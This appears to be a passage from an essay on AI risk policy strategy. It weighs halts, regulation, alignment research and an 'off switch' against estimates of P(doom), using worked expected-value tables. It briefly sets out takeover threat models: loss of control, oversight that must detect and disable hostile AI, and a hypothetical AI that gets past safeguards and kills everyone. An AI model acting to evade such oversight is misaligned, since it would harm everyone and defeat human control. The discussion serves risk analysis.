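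MIRI believes this. MIRI (2024) wrote that its policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. Until 2023 it had put more hope in a technical solution. It shifted its focus to policy because that hope had shrunk and because the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. In the comments, one defender of the new strategy said they would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention if they expected researchers to solve alignment in time.

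Near certainty of extinction also makes partial halts look almost useless. Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that shutting down 5% of AI research would not prevent 5% of the deaths, because everyone would still die, slightly later. By contrast, closing one coal-fired power station reduces warming a little. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, he calls any result short of an effective shutdown treaty "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

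The four-developer example shows how much the benefit of a partial halt depends on the level of risk. When three of the four stopped and the fourth changed nothing, the total risk fell from 18.5% to 5%. If each developer had a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 5%, the same halt would lower the total only from 99.999% to 95%. It would then do little except perhaps gain time for a treaty.

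Richard Ngo opposes the reasoning that a dangerous measure is worth trying because the world is otherwise doomed. He quotes the researcher Scott Garrabrant's argument that people who think everything is doomed should try not to make things worse. If they are right, humanity probably loses anyway. Its best hope is that they are wrong, and in that case their drastic actions could do real damage. Kokotajlo replied that the same argument would rule out surgery on a patient who will probably die without it.

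Garrabrant's argument works when the drastic action has almost no chance of success. Suppose a group is 90% sure that the risk is 99% and that a halt would lower it to 20%, and in the remaining 10% of cases the risk is only 5%. If the group's campaign for a halt has a 5% chance of success, its effect in the high-risk cases lowers the overall expected risk by about 3.6 points. To cancel that, the campaign would have to raise the risk in the low-risk cases from 5% to about 41%. If its chance of success is 0.1%, a rise of about 0.7 points in the low-risk cases is enough to cancel the benefit.

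Not everyone agrees that catastrophe is nearly certain. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. A commenter on MIRI's announcement thought alignment could be solved within ten years, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had tried an original approach and many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who looked for the ether for decades before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. If such a breakthrough removed all the risk, a 10% chance of it would lower a 95% risk by 9.5 percentage points. That would raise the break-even chance for a halt from 1.3% to about 13%.

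### Four scenarios, and the plan with the fewest conditions

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI compare a halt with three other futures and rate each for four dangers. One of these dangers is "lock-in", in which harmful values or conditions become permanent, for instance under a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
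|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The US government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Companies continue with little government interference | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Rival states slow each other down by threatening to disrupt AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

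The national project would have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid a war, control its own AI, turn its lead into dominance over every other country, and avoid a seizure of power at home. Barnett and Scher don't expect the light-touch scenario to last, because governments will want more control over such a militarily important technology. Mutual sabotage works only while each side can see and disrupt the other's projects, which may become harder if training needs fewer chips.

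The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and those in the first row describe a halt that works. Barnett and Scher list difficulty of implementation as a drawback, but the "low" ratings don't account for the chance that governments never achieve a halt. The table is therefore much stronger evidence about which future would be best than about what to work for.

In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens also gives a reason to work for the halt. Dickens counts eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, and thinks there are more. For example, AI must improve without unexpectedly large jumps, Google must be able to tell which abilities are dangerous, and an AI good enough to solve alignment must not itself be an existential threat. The plan fails if any of the eight doesn't hold. Dickens wants people to focus on the paths that depend on the fewest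 conditions, and reads Barnett and Scher's report as showing that a halt is one of those paths.

The plan with the fewest conditions may not be the most likely to succeed. If eight independent conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, all eight hold 43% of the time. A halt might have only two conditions, that governments sign an agreement and that it lasts, but if their chances are 10% and 70%, both hold 7% of the time. Dickens concedes in a footnote that what matters is the joint probability of the conditions. The number of conditions also depends on how finely someone divides the plan. The condition that the agreement lasts could be split into separate conditions about secret projects, algorithmic progress and changes of government.

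The level of risk affects this comparison more than the number of conditions does. MIRI would give some of Google's conditions very little chance. If just one of the eight had a 1% chance, the whole plan's chance would be below 1%, and the 7% halt would be far better. Dickens also recommends pursuing several plans that fail for different reasons, so that one can work when another doesn't. That recommendation doesn't depend on MIRI's pessimism. If the 43% plan and the 7% plan are independent and don't interfere with each other, there is a 47% chance that at least one succeeds.

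### Where allies part ways

For years, people who put P(doom) at 10% and people who put it above 80% mostly wanted the same things. In the discussion under Tabarrok's post, Ngo argued that the side effects of strict regulation might be dangerous enough that the two groups are no longer natural allies. The measures that those above 80% think sufficient might lead to totalitarianism, or hand AI to governments that are worse at alignment than companies are.

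Suppose strict regulation halves the risk from AI but brings a 5% chance of an equally bad catastrophe of its own.

| Risk from AI without regulation | Total risk with regulation | The same, plus 7 points for a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 16.8% |
| 80% | 43% | 50% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% gains almost nothing from the regulation, while someone who puts it at 80% gains 37 points. Matthew Barnett agreed with Ngo and added the deaths that a delay would fail to prevent, which are included in the last column. On those figures, regulation is worthwhile only if the risk from AI is above about 23%. If delay did no harm, the threshold would be 9.5%.

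The 5% is open to dispute. One commenter considered permanent totalitarian stagnation worse than extinction, which would make the side effects weigh more. The forum user Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, answered that AGI itself makes totalitarianism more likely, and supports a pause partly to allow time to prevent that. Kokotajlo opposed a general increase in regulation and wanted only rules he thought would work, so he asked Ngo which proposals had these dangers. He also thought a simple pause would be harder for AI companies to turn to their advantage than a complicated set of rules.

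A policy researcher in the same discussion thought people should ally around policies they agree on, whatever their P(doom). That seems right for milder measures such as emergency planning, which carry few of the dangers Ngo described. But the difference between a P(doom) of 10% and one of 80% is hard to set aside when the policy is a long, strictly enforced global halt.

### One probability, different reasons to survive

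People with the same P(doom) can have good reason to choose different strategies. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from four ways humanity might survive.

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
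- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. P(doom) here is the probability of extinction, near-extinction or a loss of human autonomy over the next few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of success, P(doom) is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%.

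One of their imagined forecasters gives a technical plateau a 10% chance, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, so P(doom) is 21.6%. A second forecaster who swapped the figures for alignment and a ban would get the same P(doom).

| | Expects alignment | Expects a ban |
|---|---|---|
| P(doom) | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Risk if nobody bans the research | 27% | 43% |
| Points removed if a ban becomes ten points more likely | 2.7 | 4.3 |
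| Points removed if alignment becomes ten points more likely | 4.3 | 2.7 |

If ten points are equally hard to gain either way, the first forecaster should work on alignment and the second on a ban. Their levels of risk without a ban differ in the direction the rule would predict, but P(doom) does not show this difference.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that if a ban is humanity's best hope, preventing accidents can do harm by making a ban less likely. They imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because no disaster has happened, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safeguards and kills everyone. They suggest preparing to turn accidents and near misses into support for a ban. They do not recommend letting accidents happen, and they accept that preventing any particular one may hardly affect the chance of a ban. Someone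 who expects alignment or oversight to succeed has much less need for such preparation.

They are also pessimistic about relying on oversight for very long. A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to 63% over a thousand years, so careful development would have to keep making AI safer rather than hold the risk constant at a low level.

### What someone unsure of both can do

Many people don't know how high the risk is or whether governments could agree to a halt, but they can still prepare for one. Barnett and Scher's "off switch" is the legal and technical means of stopping dangerous AI development worldwide, including ways to monitor chips and verify that nobody is cheating. Building it doesn't commit anyone to using it, and countries can support it without agreeing on the level of risk. They might want to use it against terrorists or a single rogue system even if they don't expect to need a general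 halt.

The next table compares three strategies for the earlier high-risk and low-risk examples. It gives the expected risk in percentage points and adds seven points wherever a ten-year halt happens. It assumes that the off switch diverts some effort from safety research, and that its owners wait for clear evidence of danger, which adds two points if the risk is high.

| Situation | Careful development only | Campaign for an immediate halt | Build an off switch, then decide |
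|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 5%, halt attainable | 4.8 | 9 | 4.9 |
| Risk 5%, halt unattainable | 4.8 | 5 | 4.9 |
| Risk 60%, halt attainable | 58 | 27 | 29 |
| Risk 60%, halt unattainable | 58 | 60.5 | 59 |

The off switch is not the best choice in any row, but it is never more than two points worse than the best. If the two levels of risk, 5% and 60%, are equally likely and a halt has a 10% chance of being attainable, the off switch beats both alternatives by about one point on average. Someone sure that the risk is 5% should skip the off switch. If they are instead sure that it is 60%, they should campaign for an immediate halt when the chance that one is attainable is above 43%, and stick to careful development when it is below about 3%.

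All this depends on finding out in time whether AI is dangerous. If AI looks safe until just before a catastrophe, nobody uses the off switch, and the effort spent on it is wasted. A forum user called Froolow, who built a model of AI risk, therefore wants funders to spend much more on finding out whether the world is a high-risk or a low-risk one. Froolow also advises them to prepare a strategy for each. A plan designed for the average risk in the table, 32.5%, would suit neither world.

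Some of the information would be useful in any case. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, and the trend in how much computing power frontier models need matters in all four of their scenarios. It also affects how long inspectors could enforce a halt. Kokotajlo proposes that companies at least publish what their internal systems can do, what goals and limits those systems are supposed to have, and why the companies believe the systems have them. Outside experts could then criticise weak arguments before a company builds the next system, and governments would have more information when deciding whether to stop it.
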